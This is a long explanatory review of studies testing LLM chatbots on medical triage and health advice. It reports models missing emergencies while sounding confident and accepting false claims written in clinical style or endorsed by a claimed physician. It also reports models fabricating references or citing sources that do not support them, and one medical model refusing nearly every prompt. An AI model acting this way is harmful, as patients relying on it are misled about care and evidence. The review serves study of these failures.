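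Nothing in the first reply showed that it depended on a question GPT-4o hadn't asked. The reply was sympathetic and orderly, and it ended with advice to see a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse, much like nearly all the answers Reis and colleagues examined. GPT-4o could usually name a relevant condition when it had the whole scenario, so lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain most of what went wrong in the trial. The illusion concerned the help the user was getting, which looked like a consultation but lacked the questions a doctor asks to find out what the patient has left out.

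### Why exams and simulated patients failed to predict this

Developers often support claims about their models' medical ability with scores on licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of exam questions, and the models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark for humans. Those scores poorly predicted how people would do with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario.

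In a medical exam question, someone has already decided which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first account and a case prepared in this way. Doctors close the gap by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the diagnosis that was finally accepted in 66 cases. MedQA doesn't test this skill. Its questions are multiple choice, so the right answer is always among the options, and the model doesn't have to explain anything to a worried layperson.

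Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, which seems a better test than one with no conversation. GPT-4o was told to use plain language and to act as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

The simulated patients were also far too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. When their accuracy was ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real users' accuracy was only about two or three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' accuracy. A likely reason is that a language model reads the scenario in much the same way each time and picks out the relevant symptoms even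 when instructed to act as a layperson. Real people forget some symptoms, emphasize the wrong ones or ask questions that steer the answer, such as whether stress could be the cause.

Judging the real conversations directly is difficult too. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters used a tool for assessing doctors' communication to evaluate twelve of the trial's conversations. When a model failed to respond, one rater interpreted this as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

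### Invented illnesses and models from 2024

The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine they were ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI at Stanford University, points out in The Star's article that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone in real pain might do better than the participants, because they can say exactly where it hurts and answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, or worse, because they may be too frightened to think clearly.

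Users seem to make some of the same mistakes outside the experiment. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed real health conversations with chatbots and found that users left out context, apparently without meaning to, and asked leading questions. The study didn't measure whether those users then made good decisions, so it can't show how much harm the omissions did.

The comparison also matters. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), encourages patients to use these tools, and says in Riddle's article that their advice is "substantially better than nothing". His UCSF colleague Sumant Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, advises patients not to use publicly available models for diagnosis or triage. The trial can't settle this disagreement, because every group had some source of information. It found that chatbots were no better than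 ordinary searching for fairly common conditions in a country with a good public health website. The result could differ for someone with a rare disease or no reliable website in their own language.

The most obvious objection is that the models are old, since the trial ran from August to October 2024. OpenAI told The New York Times (in an article reprinted by The Star) that it had phased out the model used in the study, that its newer models were much better at health questions, and that current ChatGPT models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions would address one of the main failures in the trial if they are the right questions and users answer them.

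A GP who co-authored the trial responds to this objection in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, arguing that studies of newer systems used for triage suggest the same problems remain. But the best-known of those studies, a test of ChatGPT Health, used written cases with no human users, so it can't show whether exchanges between people and chatbots have improved.

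Other tests of newer models have had mixed results. Researchers at Mass General Brigham gave models each case in stages, as a doctor would encounter it. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses beforehand. A patient at home is usually at that early stage, with symptoms and no test results. However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that five newer models triaged about six percentage points better from messages written like a patient's than from exam-style prompts.

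### Later trials with human users

There appears to be no published trial yet in which members of the public used a model newer than those of 2024 to decide whether and where to seek care. Whether the gap has closed is therefore unknown. Several recent studies have put chatbots in front of real patients, but they asked other questions:

- *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot built to take patients' histories before they saw a specialist. Its main measures were the length of the consultation, the coordination of care and the ease of communication.
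- Google's chatbot took histories from 98 patients while doctors watched every chat. The doctors never had to stop one on preset safety grounds but corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group.
- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared three versions of an AI agent that helps people prepare for an appointment. All three groups used the agent, so the comparison can't show whether it was better than no agent.

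A doctor was already involved in each of these studies. A chatbot may well be useful in that situation, but the Oxford participants had to decide whether they needed a doctor.

An earlier German experiment tested something closer to that decision. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 laypeople to judge how urgently a patient needed care, before and after reading advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app designed to assess symptoms. The cases came from descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek help. Accuracy barely changed with ChatGPT's advice, from 54.8% to 54.2%, but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's.

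The participants read a finished answer instead of chatting, and ChatGPT had received the patient's whole description, so omitted symptoms can't explain why its advice didn't help. Ada's success shows that laypeople can benefit from automated advice, at least from a good system built for the purpose. In separate interviews, some people told Kopka and colleagues that they trusted a system more when using it felt like a social interaction, and some wanted to know how certain it was.

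A much larger trial could show whether newer models do better. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes how 6,360 people judged short medical cases, first unaided and then with either one of two DeepSeek models or a search engine. One of the models, r1, reasons at length before it answers. The trial finished in July 2025, but no results seem to be public.

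A smaller trial in Pakistan tests a remedy for the failures in the Oxford conversations. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, 220 people will work through medical scenarios with GPT-4o. One group gets the standard chatbot. The other gets a version instructed to ask about the patient's history before suggesting anything, then list the possible conditions, how likely each one is and what level of care to seek. Because both groups use the same model, a difference in their results would point to how the conversation is run rather than to the model's medical knowledge. The trial began in July 2026 and should finish in July 2027.

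## ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT for health questions. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI promised to help people feel more "informed, prepared, and confident" about their health. Users could connect their medical records and wellness apps, though at first they had to join a waitlist, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026). OpenAI intended the product to advise people on how soon to see a clinician, but not to make formal diagnoses.

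Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, began to test that advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the product under-triaged 52% of emergencies, rating them less urgent than they were. The test involved no human users, so any mistakes came from the product.

### What the 52% is made of

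The team wrote 30 medical scenarios across 21 clinical areas. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests, which made 60 cases. The team then varied four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether someone had commented on how serious the symptoms were, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. This gave 16 variations of each case and 960 responses in all.

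ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians on the team had independently set the right level for each vignette, using clinical guidelines. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer, with these results:

| Right answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
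| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Some coverage mistook ChatGPT Health's accuracy rates for failure rates. The abstract of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* mentions failures at the two extremes of urgency and then gives 35% and 48% in brackets. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reported these as failure rates, but the paper's supplement lists both as accuracy. ChatGPT Health was therefore wrong in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases and 52% of responses to emergencies, as Lin correctly told family doctors in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

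The emergency row is also much weaker evidence than its 64 responses suggest, because they come from four vignettes covering only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four more textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six conditions, the miss rate is 33 in 192, or 17%. The same reviewer remarked in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the 16 variations hardly changed the answers, so the team had not really tested the product 960 times.

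### How the wrong answers were worded

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's peak breathing flow was 62% of its usual best and carbon dioxide was building up in the blood, which together point to approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but discounted it because the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and the patient could still speak in full sentences. It recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

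The 23-year-old patient with ketoacidosis had type 1 diabetes, blood glucose more than three times the top of the normal range, and blood that was already slightly too acidic. One answer correctly identified "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but still recommended evaluation within 24–48 hours. Another described the patient's potassium and creatinine as "currently okay, which is reassuring", and advised emergency care sooner if the patient developed persistent vomiting. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency, even when mild.

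These answers contain a lot of accurate medical information. A doctor reading the second case would immediately notice that the advice doesn't fit the diagnosis. A patient would notice only if they already knew that mild ketoacidosis needs urgent treatment, and a patient who knew that would have little reason to ask. The correct diagnosis and careful reading of the blood tests could make the bad recommendation more persuasive than a vague answer, although the study didn't test this on readers.

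More information didn't reliably help, either. Adding measurements raised accuracy from 55% to 78% across the vignettes with a single right answer, mostly because normal results stopped the product from sending healthy people to a doctor. But for ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health made no errors in 16 responses based on symptoms alone, and five in 16 when it also had the blood tests that proved the diagnosis. Four of those five errors involved patients described as Black, but chance could easily explain that in so small a sample, and the study found no significant effect of race overall.

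### A friend's opinion and the crisis banner

Some prompts included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In the borderline vignettes, where the physicians accepted two levels, these remarks raised the share of responses with a shifted recommendation from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, meaning that the odds of a shift were 11.7 times as high with the remark. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The larger number comes from a statistical model that compares each vignette with itself.

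This test doesn't show that a dismissive relative would stop ChatGPT Health from recognising an emergency. The abstract says that when family or friends played down symptoms, most shifts were toward less urgent care, but the majority was 21 of 40 shifts, and some of the remarks raised false alarms instead of giving false reassurance. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range that physicians accepted. In the more serious cases with one right answer, under-triage was slightly lower with a remark (13%) than without one (18%), though the difference could be due to chance.

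The team also tested whether a "Help is available" banner, which links to the American suicide and crisis line, appeared when patients described suicidal thoughts. They used seven scenarios, each with and without measurements, and the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. For one patient who had a specific method in mind, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

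Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* quotes a senior author who calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The supplement's counts support only the weaker claim that the alerts were erratic. An alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, in 23 of 96 to patients with active thoughts who mentioned no method, and in 2 of 32 to patients with passive thoughts. All 23 alerts in the second group came from a single scenario. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers wrote that they had found no systematic relationship with severity. Erratic alerts are still a problem, because users may take the absence of one as a sign that they are not in danger.

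### Whether the answer format caused the misses

In every prompt, the Mount Sinai researchers told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message, write a short explanation, pick one letter from A to D and give a confidence percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question. Before publication, a reviewer objected that patients don't write like this and that a free answer might hedge more. The researchers replied that a fixed format makes answers countable and repeatable, and they added the restriction to the paper's limitations.

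Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They wrote 17 scenarios and gave them to five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. As mentioned earlier, the models were more accurate on patient-style messages than on exam-style prompts (70.1% against 63.6%).

The most striking result came from the asthma case, which the team ran 25 times per model in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. The two Claude models were right all 25 times in both formats. The team concluded in March that forcing the models to choose a letter was the main cause of the failures.

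Their second study contradicted much of that conclusion. This time they gave six models the basic version of Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 vignettes, without added remarks or obstacles. They also rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words, keeping every fact, and had a physician check the rewrites.

| Format | Emergencies under-triaged | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, word for word | 17% | 81.8% |
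| Original wording, answer instructions removed | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient's wording, one letter only | 21% | 84.4% |

Free-text answers now did worst, and requiring a letter answer improved the results. The later version of the paper was therefore retitled *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, changing "not" to "not only" and "drives triage failure" to "shapes measured triage failure". It no longer supports the general claim that natural conversation fixes triage failures, and it acknowledges that its design can't show that the failures come from format *rather than* capability.

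The 50% comes from two language models that judged each free answer and converted it into a letter based on its main recommendation. Every answer they marked as a missed emergency was one level below emergency care, at 24–48 hours. For the patient who had symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The scale has no letter for conditional advice like this. About 60% of all the free answers made emergency care conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient.

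Scoring can't explain the whole difference, though, because the models generated the free answers and the letters separately. Requiring a letter may have changed the advice as well as how it was scored.

In a companion paper, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect inside three small open models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. Answering freely instead of with a letter raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest, Gemma 3 4B, but lowered it by 10 points in Gemma 3 12B and by about 7 in Qwen3-8B (the last difference was not statistically significant). The team then trained a simple classifier to tell emergencies from other cases using only the model's internal activity as it read the case. The classifier was almost perfect in both formats, with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. Just before the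 model wrote its letter, the information was weaker, and the internal features that the team had linked to medical content were inactive.

This fits the ketoacidosis answers fairly well, since the facts seem to have been available there too, but the recommendation did not follow from them. However, a model does not necessarily use the information that a classifier can extract from it, and these models are much smaller than those behind most commercial chatbots.

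### What survives the dispute

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, where they work. Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded that it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model, so the newer models' better results with the original prompt could be due to greater ability as well as to the test itself. The two teams' headline numbers are also closer than they look. On the basic versions of the four emergency vignettes, which Fraile Navarro's team used, ChatGPT Health missed one of four, while the six other models missed 17%.

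The 52% figure can't serve as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use because it depends on two conditions. Similar models can also score from 17% to 50% on the same four vignettes, depending on how they have to answer.

The models repeatedly failed to send the asthma patient to the emergency department, but doctors disagree about whether this was an error. When the patient described only symptoms, ChatGPT Health chose care within 24–48 hours in 15 of 16 responses. The six other models mostly recommended less urgent care than the emergency department in every format. Three doctors judged that this patient had to go there, but the physician who audited the second study disagreed, so some of what the test counts as error may be disagreement among doctors.

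The ketoacidosis case with blood tests is the clearest remaining failure. Nobody in the dispute defends waiting a day or two, and the six other models sent this patient to the emergency department every time, in every format. However, those models were tested only on the basic version of the case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues separately gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variations of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette. It recommended emergency care in all eight variations without a remark from a friend or relative, but in only one of the eight with such a remark. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. This vulnerability to remarks, which Ramaswamy and colleagues found only in borderline cases, can therefore affect at least one model's advice in a real emergency.

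ChatGPT Health's confidence percentages gave readers almost no help in telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They averaged 79.3% when the recommendation was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, which, given the spread of the scores, amounts to an AUC of roughly 0.6. This small difference seems to come from some vignettes being easier than others, because confidence did not predict accuracy among responses to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found a similar problem in other products. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 responses, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency.

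The dispute over letters barely touches the crisis banner, which either appeared or didn't.

### OpenAI's response and newer versions

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how the product performs in real situations. The company also told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations with follow-up questions, that only a limited number of users had access, and that it was still improving the model before a wider release.

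The point about follow-up questions is fair, and the second study's conditional answers support it, but that doesn't show that real conversations go better. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that they go worse because patients leave things out, and the Oxford trial found this with older models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think neither side's evidence can show whether real conversations go better or worse. They propose a test that scripts the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice, and they call this the most important experiment missing from the field. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

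On 23 July OpenAI opened the product, now called Health in ChatGPT, to adults across the United States, including those on the free plan. A lawsuit filed in a California court the day before sought to halt it until independent auditors verified that it was safe, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI executives said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model on the free plan, had made "meaningful gains" in recognising when someone may need urgent care, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports.

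OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a comparison in which physicians reviewed 3,500 responses to representative health conversations. It reports that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or necessary referrals less often than older models did, and less often than physicians who had unlimited time to write their own answers. The result is encouraging, but a representative set of conversations probably includes few patients whose asthma is slowly getting worse.

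Mount Sinai's team plans to test updated versions, but no one appears to have published a repeat of its test on the current product. The closest independent evidence comes from a test of general-purpose chatbots on breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT-5.5 identified all the warning signs in 44 of the 50. The cases differ from Mount Sinai's, so the drop from 52% in that test to 8% in this one doesn't measure how much ChatGPT has improved.

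## False medical claims in clinical language and with made-up references

ChatGPT Health's worst answers contained accurate readings of blood tests, and the report that Joe Riley trusted cited medical research. Readers tend to take professional wording and citations as signs that someone competent has checked the content. Models easily produce both and also receive both as input. Hospitals use models to summarise patients' records, and chatbots search the web, so a false claim in a record or on a web page can reach a patient through a model.

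### False advice in discharge notes

Another Mount Sinai study, *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2026, The Lancet Digital Health), tested whether models catch such claims. It covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, figures that also appear in the Lancet editorial text in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions only nine models and more than a million prompts.

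The false claims came from three collections. For the first, physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. For the second, physicians chose 140 examples of misinformation from online forums, including a recommendation to insert garlic rectally for the immune system. The third was a set of short invented cases that physicians validated.

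The neutral prompt, which Science-Based Medicine quotes, asked the model whether a recommendation contained "any medically incorrect information". Even with this instruction, the models accepted 32% of the false claims. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports a rate of 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the forum posts.

Omar suggests in Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* that models judge whether a claim sounds like something a trustworthy source would say. Training could easily produce this habit. Most recommendations in real discharge notes are sound, and the unsound ones appear without corrections, whereas forum users often correct myths in the replies. A model trained on both kinds of text would learn that clinical prose usually goes along with true claims. Readers rely on the same association when they trust a convincing referral letter. *Multilayered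 Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* uses the term "clinical language shielding" for false claims that exploit this association.

The 46% and 9% figures come from different collections of claims, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of style. Live Science reports incorrectly that the researchers put the exact same claim into both styles. The garlic myth is outlandish, and many websites have probably debunked it, whereas cold milk for a sore oesophagus sounds like something a doctor might suggest. Acceptance was also low for the invented clinical cases, which is hard to explain if clinical wording alone makes models accept false claims. Writing every claim in both styles would be a better test.

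Every item contained a false claim, so a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. MediPhi, a model built for medicine, accepted 0% of the claims because it refused to answer almost every prompt. A model that rejects the claim about cold milk might reject good advice as well, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how well a model can distinguish between the two.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, accepted about 64%. Models trained for medicine generally did worse than general-purpose ones. The best-known model in the test dates from 2024, so the average acceptance rate of 32% is a poor guide to today's leading chatbots.

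### When a senior doctor endorses a wrong answer

Omar and colleagues also supported the false claims with ten kinds of bad argument. Most of these made the models less likely to accept the claims or had little effect. Saying that many people support a claim lowered the acceptance rate by almost 20 percentage points, perhaps because such phrases often accompany dubious claims in the training text or because they hint that something in the prompt is wrong.

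In the more detailed accounts of the study, endorsement by a senior clinician made models less sceptical, although Live Science lists it among the arguments that made them more sceptical. According to Science-Based Medicine, acceptance of false claims rose from 32% to 35% when the prompt included an endorsement from a clinician with over 20 years of experience, and to 34% when it included a warning of serious consequences from ignoring the advice. The increases are small, and the clinician prompt also asked a different question, whether the statement was "medically correct", which could account for part of the difference.

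Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) found a much larger effect in *Who Endorsed It?*. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, then repeated each question with an added line saying that someone thought the answer was, for example, B. In medicine, this person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The line included no reasons for the endorsement, so only the person's rank changed.

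As a measure of confidence they used entropy, which they calculated from the token probabilities pᵢ of the answer letters:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one letter, and highest when every letter is equally likely. A fall in entropy therefore means that the model has become more confident. The clearest results came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, the exam questions that Bean and colleagues also used:

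| Who endorses an answer | Accuracy if the endorsed answer is right | Accuracy if it is wrong | Change in entropy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54.3% | 54.3% | – |
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% | +0.13 |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% | +0.11 |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% | +0.11 |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% | −0.26 |

A physician's wrong endorsement lowered accuracy by 36 points and made the model more confident. A student's correct endorsement also lowered accuracy, by 13 points for a first-year student, and two of the Gemma models showed a similar pattern. The two studies largely agree. In both, endorsement by a senior doctor made models more likely to accept a false claim. A source with little standing, such as a student or "many people", could make them less likely to accept a claim, whether it was true or false.

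The difference in size probably comes from the tests. Mammen and colleagues used small models on hard questions, where a hint toward one letter can easily change the answer. Without any endorsement, at least three of the models scored below 28% on MedQA, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Deferring to a physician is reasonable for a model that gets 54% of questions right. If the physician is right with probability q, the table gives an expected accuracy of 0.924q + 0.187(1 − q), which is better than 0.543 whenever q is above about 0.48. Real physicians should easily be right that often. But the model can't check whether a physician is involved, and anyone can type the sentence.

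Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are just as susceptible, but their method can't show whether this is true. They measured the probabilities of the answer letters instead of letting the models write out a response, so the reasoning models apparently had no chance to reason.

Their last experiment bears on the question of style. They took about 30 questions per subject and wrote correct answers to each in an expert's style and in a novice's, without saying who was speaking. They recorded the model's internal activity on both and calculated the average difference, layer by layer:

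v = mean activity (expert style) − mean activity (novice style)

When they subtracted v while the models answered exam questions, a physician's wrong endorsement misled the models less. Adding v made endorsements from low-ranking people more persuasive. Since v came only from writing style and the endorsements gave only a job title, the models seem to represent expert writing style and expert job titles in partly the same way. The evidence would be stronger if they had also reported the effect of subtracting an unrelated vector of the same size.

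### The BMJ Open audit

Tiller and colleagues (2026) audited how five chatbots answered questions that invite misinformation. They ran the audit in February 2025 and published it in BMJ Open as *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*. The free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek each answered 50 questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the answers, classing them as problematic if they could plausibly steer a layperson towards ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional guidance.

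HealthDay (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* gives some of the counts for open questions, and the totals supply the rest:

| Rating | Open questions | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not problematic | 51 | 75 |
| Somewhat problematic | 34 | 41 |
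| Highly problematic | 40 (32%) | 9 (7%) |

Closed questions often had one correct answer, while open ones usually called for a list. A list gives a chatbot more chances to include something harmful, just as longer lists gave the models in the Oxford trial more chances to name a correct condition. Open questions are also closer to how people ask for advice.

The five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality. According to BMJ Group's press release, 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic. TagTeam's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* instead reports that 58% were somewhat or highly problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's. TagTeam's version fits the other figures better, but "wrong" in its headline is too strong, because the raters also marked answers down for being incomplete or for giving unscientific views equal weight.

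The chatbots wrote their 124 problematic answers in much the same way as their 126 acceptable ones, with confidence and few caveats. They declined only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. A reader would have had little in the tone to help tell good answers from bad, though the audit didn't test this with readers.

The 49.6% figure also can't be used as an error rate for ordinary health questions, because Tiller and colleagues wrote prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The audit also tested only free products, which are now nearly two years old.

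The chatbots' references were worse than their answers. The median reference was only 40% complete, according to the abstract that Patient Safety Learning (2026) reproduces, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list in 25 attempts.

### References that don't exist

Fabricated references are an old problem. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) checked 115 references that ChatGPT-3.5 had attached to 30 short medical papers. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, a model can easily learn the format of a reference because it follows a pattern, but the details of any one paper are arbitrary, like a person's birthday. A model can write a fake reference in seconds, but disproving it takes much longer. Software maintainers have had the same problem with made-up vulnerability reports.

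The problem persists in free chatbots. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* (De Caro, Della Rocca et al., 2026) tested four of them in March 2026 by asking in Italian for ten articles on each of three health topics, with each request made three times. Of the 360 references requested, 128 were real articles with correct details. Out of 90 requested from each chatbot, Grok supplied 71 of these, ChatGPT 46, Perplexity 11 and Meta AI none. Perplexity, Joe Riley's favourite, scored lower partly because it listed other kinds of documents instead of articles. The study used the versions available without an account, which the researchers identified as older models such as GPT-4o and Grok-2.

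*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found made-up citations from every AI tool it tested except OpenEvidence, a specialised medical product.

Language models that can search the web make up fewer references, but they still make up some. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked more than 53,000 web addresses cited by ten systems. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These pages probably never existed, although the archive may have missed some real ones.

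In a second test, with questions from 32 fields, medicine had one of the highest rates of dead links of any kind. Dead links made up 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's medical citations, 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a small program that tests whether a web address works, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing addresses that had already failed.

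### Real sources that don't support the answer

A working link proves that a page exists, but not that the page supports the claim. David Bond complained that Riley's report cited real studies for claims they didn't support, which is harder to fix than a broken link. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that about 30% of the individual statements GPT-4o made with web search were not supported by their sources.

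*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) is the largest recent test of the AI Overviews that appear above Google's search results. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google and received an Overview for 96.4% of them. They used a program to compare 12,175 cited statements with the pages cited for them. After correcting for the program's errors, they estimate that the pages supported 57% of the statements, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. One Overview contained advice for a parent to keep their child awake after a bump to the head, which none of its cited pages recommended.

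GPT-4.1 also graded the Overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content. In emergencies, the Overviews referred people to care with appropriate urgency 95% of the time. But where physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the Overviews contained one.

Overviews whose statements were better supported by their sources were no more accurate (a correlation of 0.01). Those without citations scored about the same as the rest, 40% against 39%. Neither the presence of citations nor a professional tone therefore helped readers judge whether to trust a whole Overview. Because this comparison was between whole answers, an individual statement that its source supports may still be more likely to be accurate than one without support.

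Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may write much of the answer from what it learned in training and then find matching pages, although their study can't confirm this. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes related evidence from van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a search-based model and found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

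Requiring an exact quotation for every claim would make checking easier, because a program can confirm that the words appear in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this on clinical claims. Three small models failed to attach an exact quotation to more than 40% of their claims. The other models mostly managed it, and larger ones generally did better.

A language model can quote a source exactly and still give false information if the source is wrong. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a Swedish team led by Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease called bixonimania in early 2024 and described it in two blog posts and two fake research reports. The reports' lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the text mentioned *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*. Futurism reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity still treated the disease as real. ChatGPT's answers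 first described it as probably made up, then a few days later as real.

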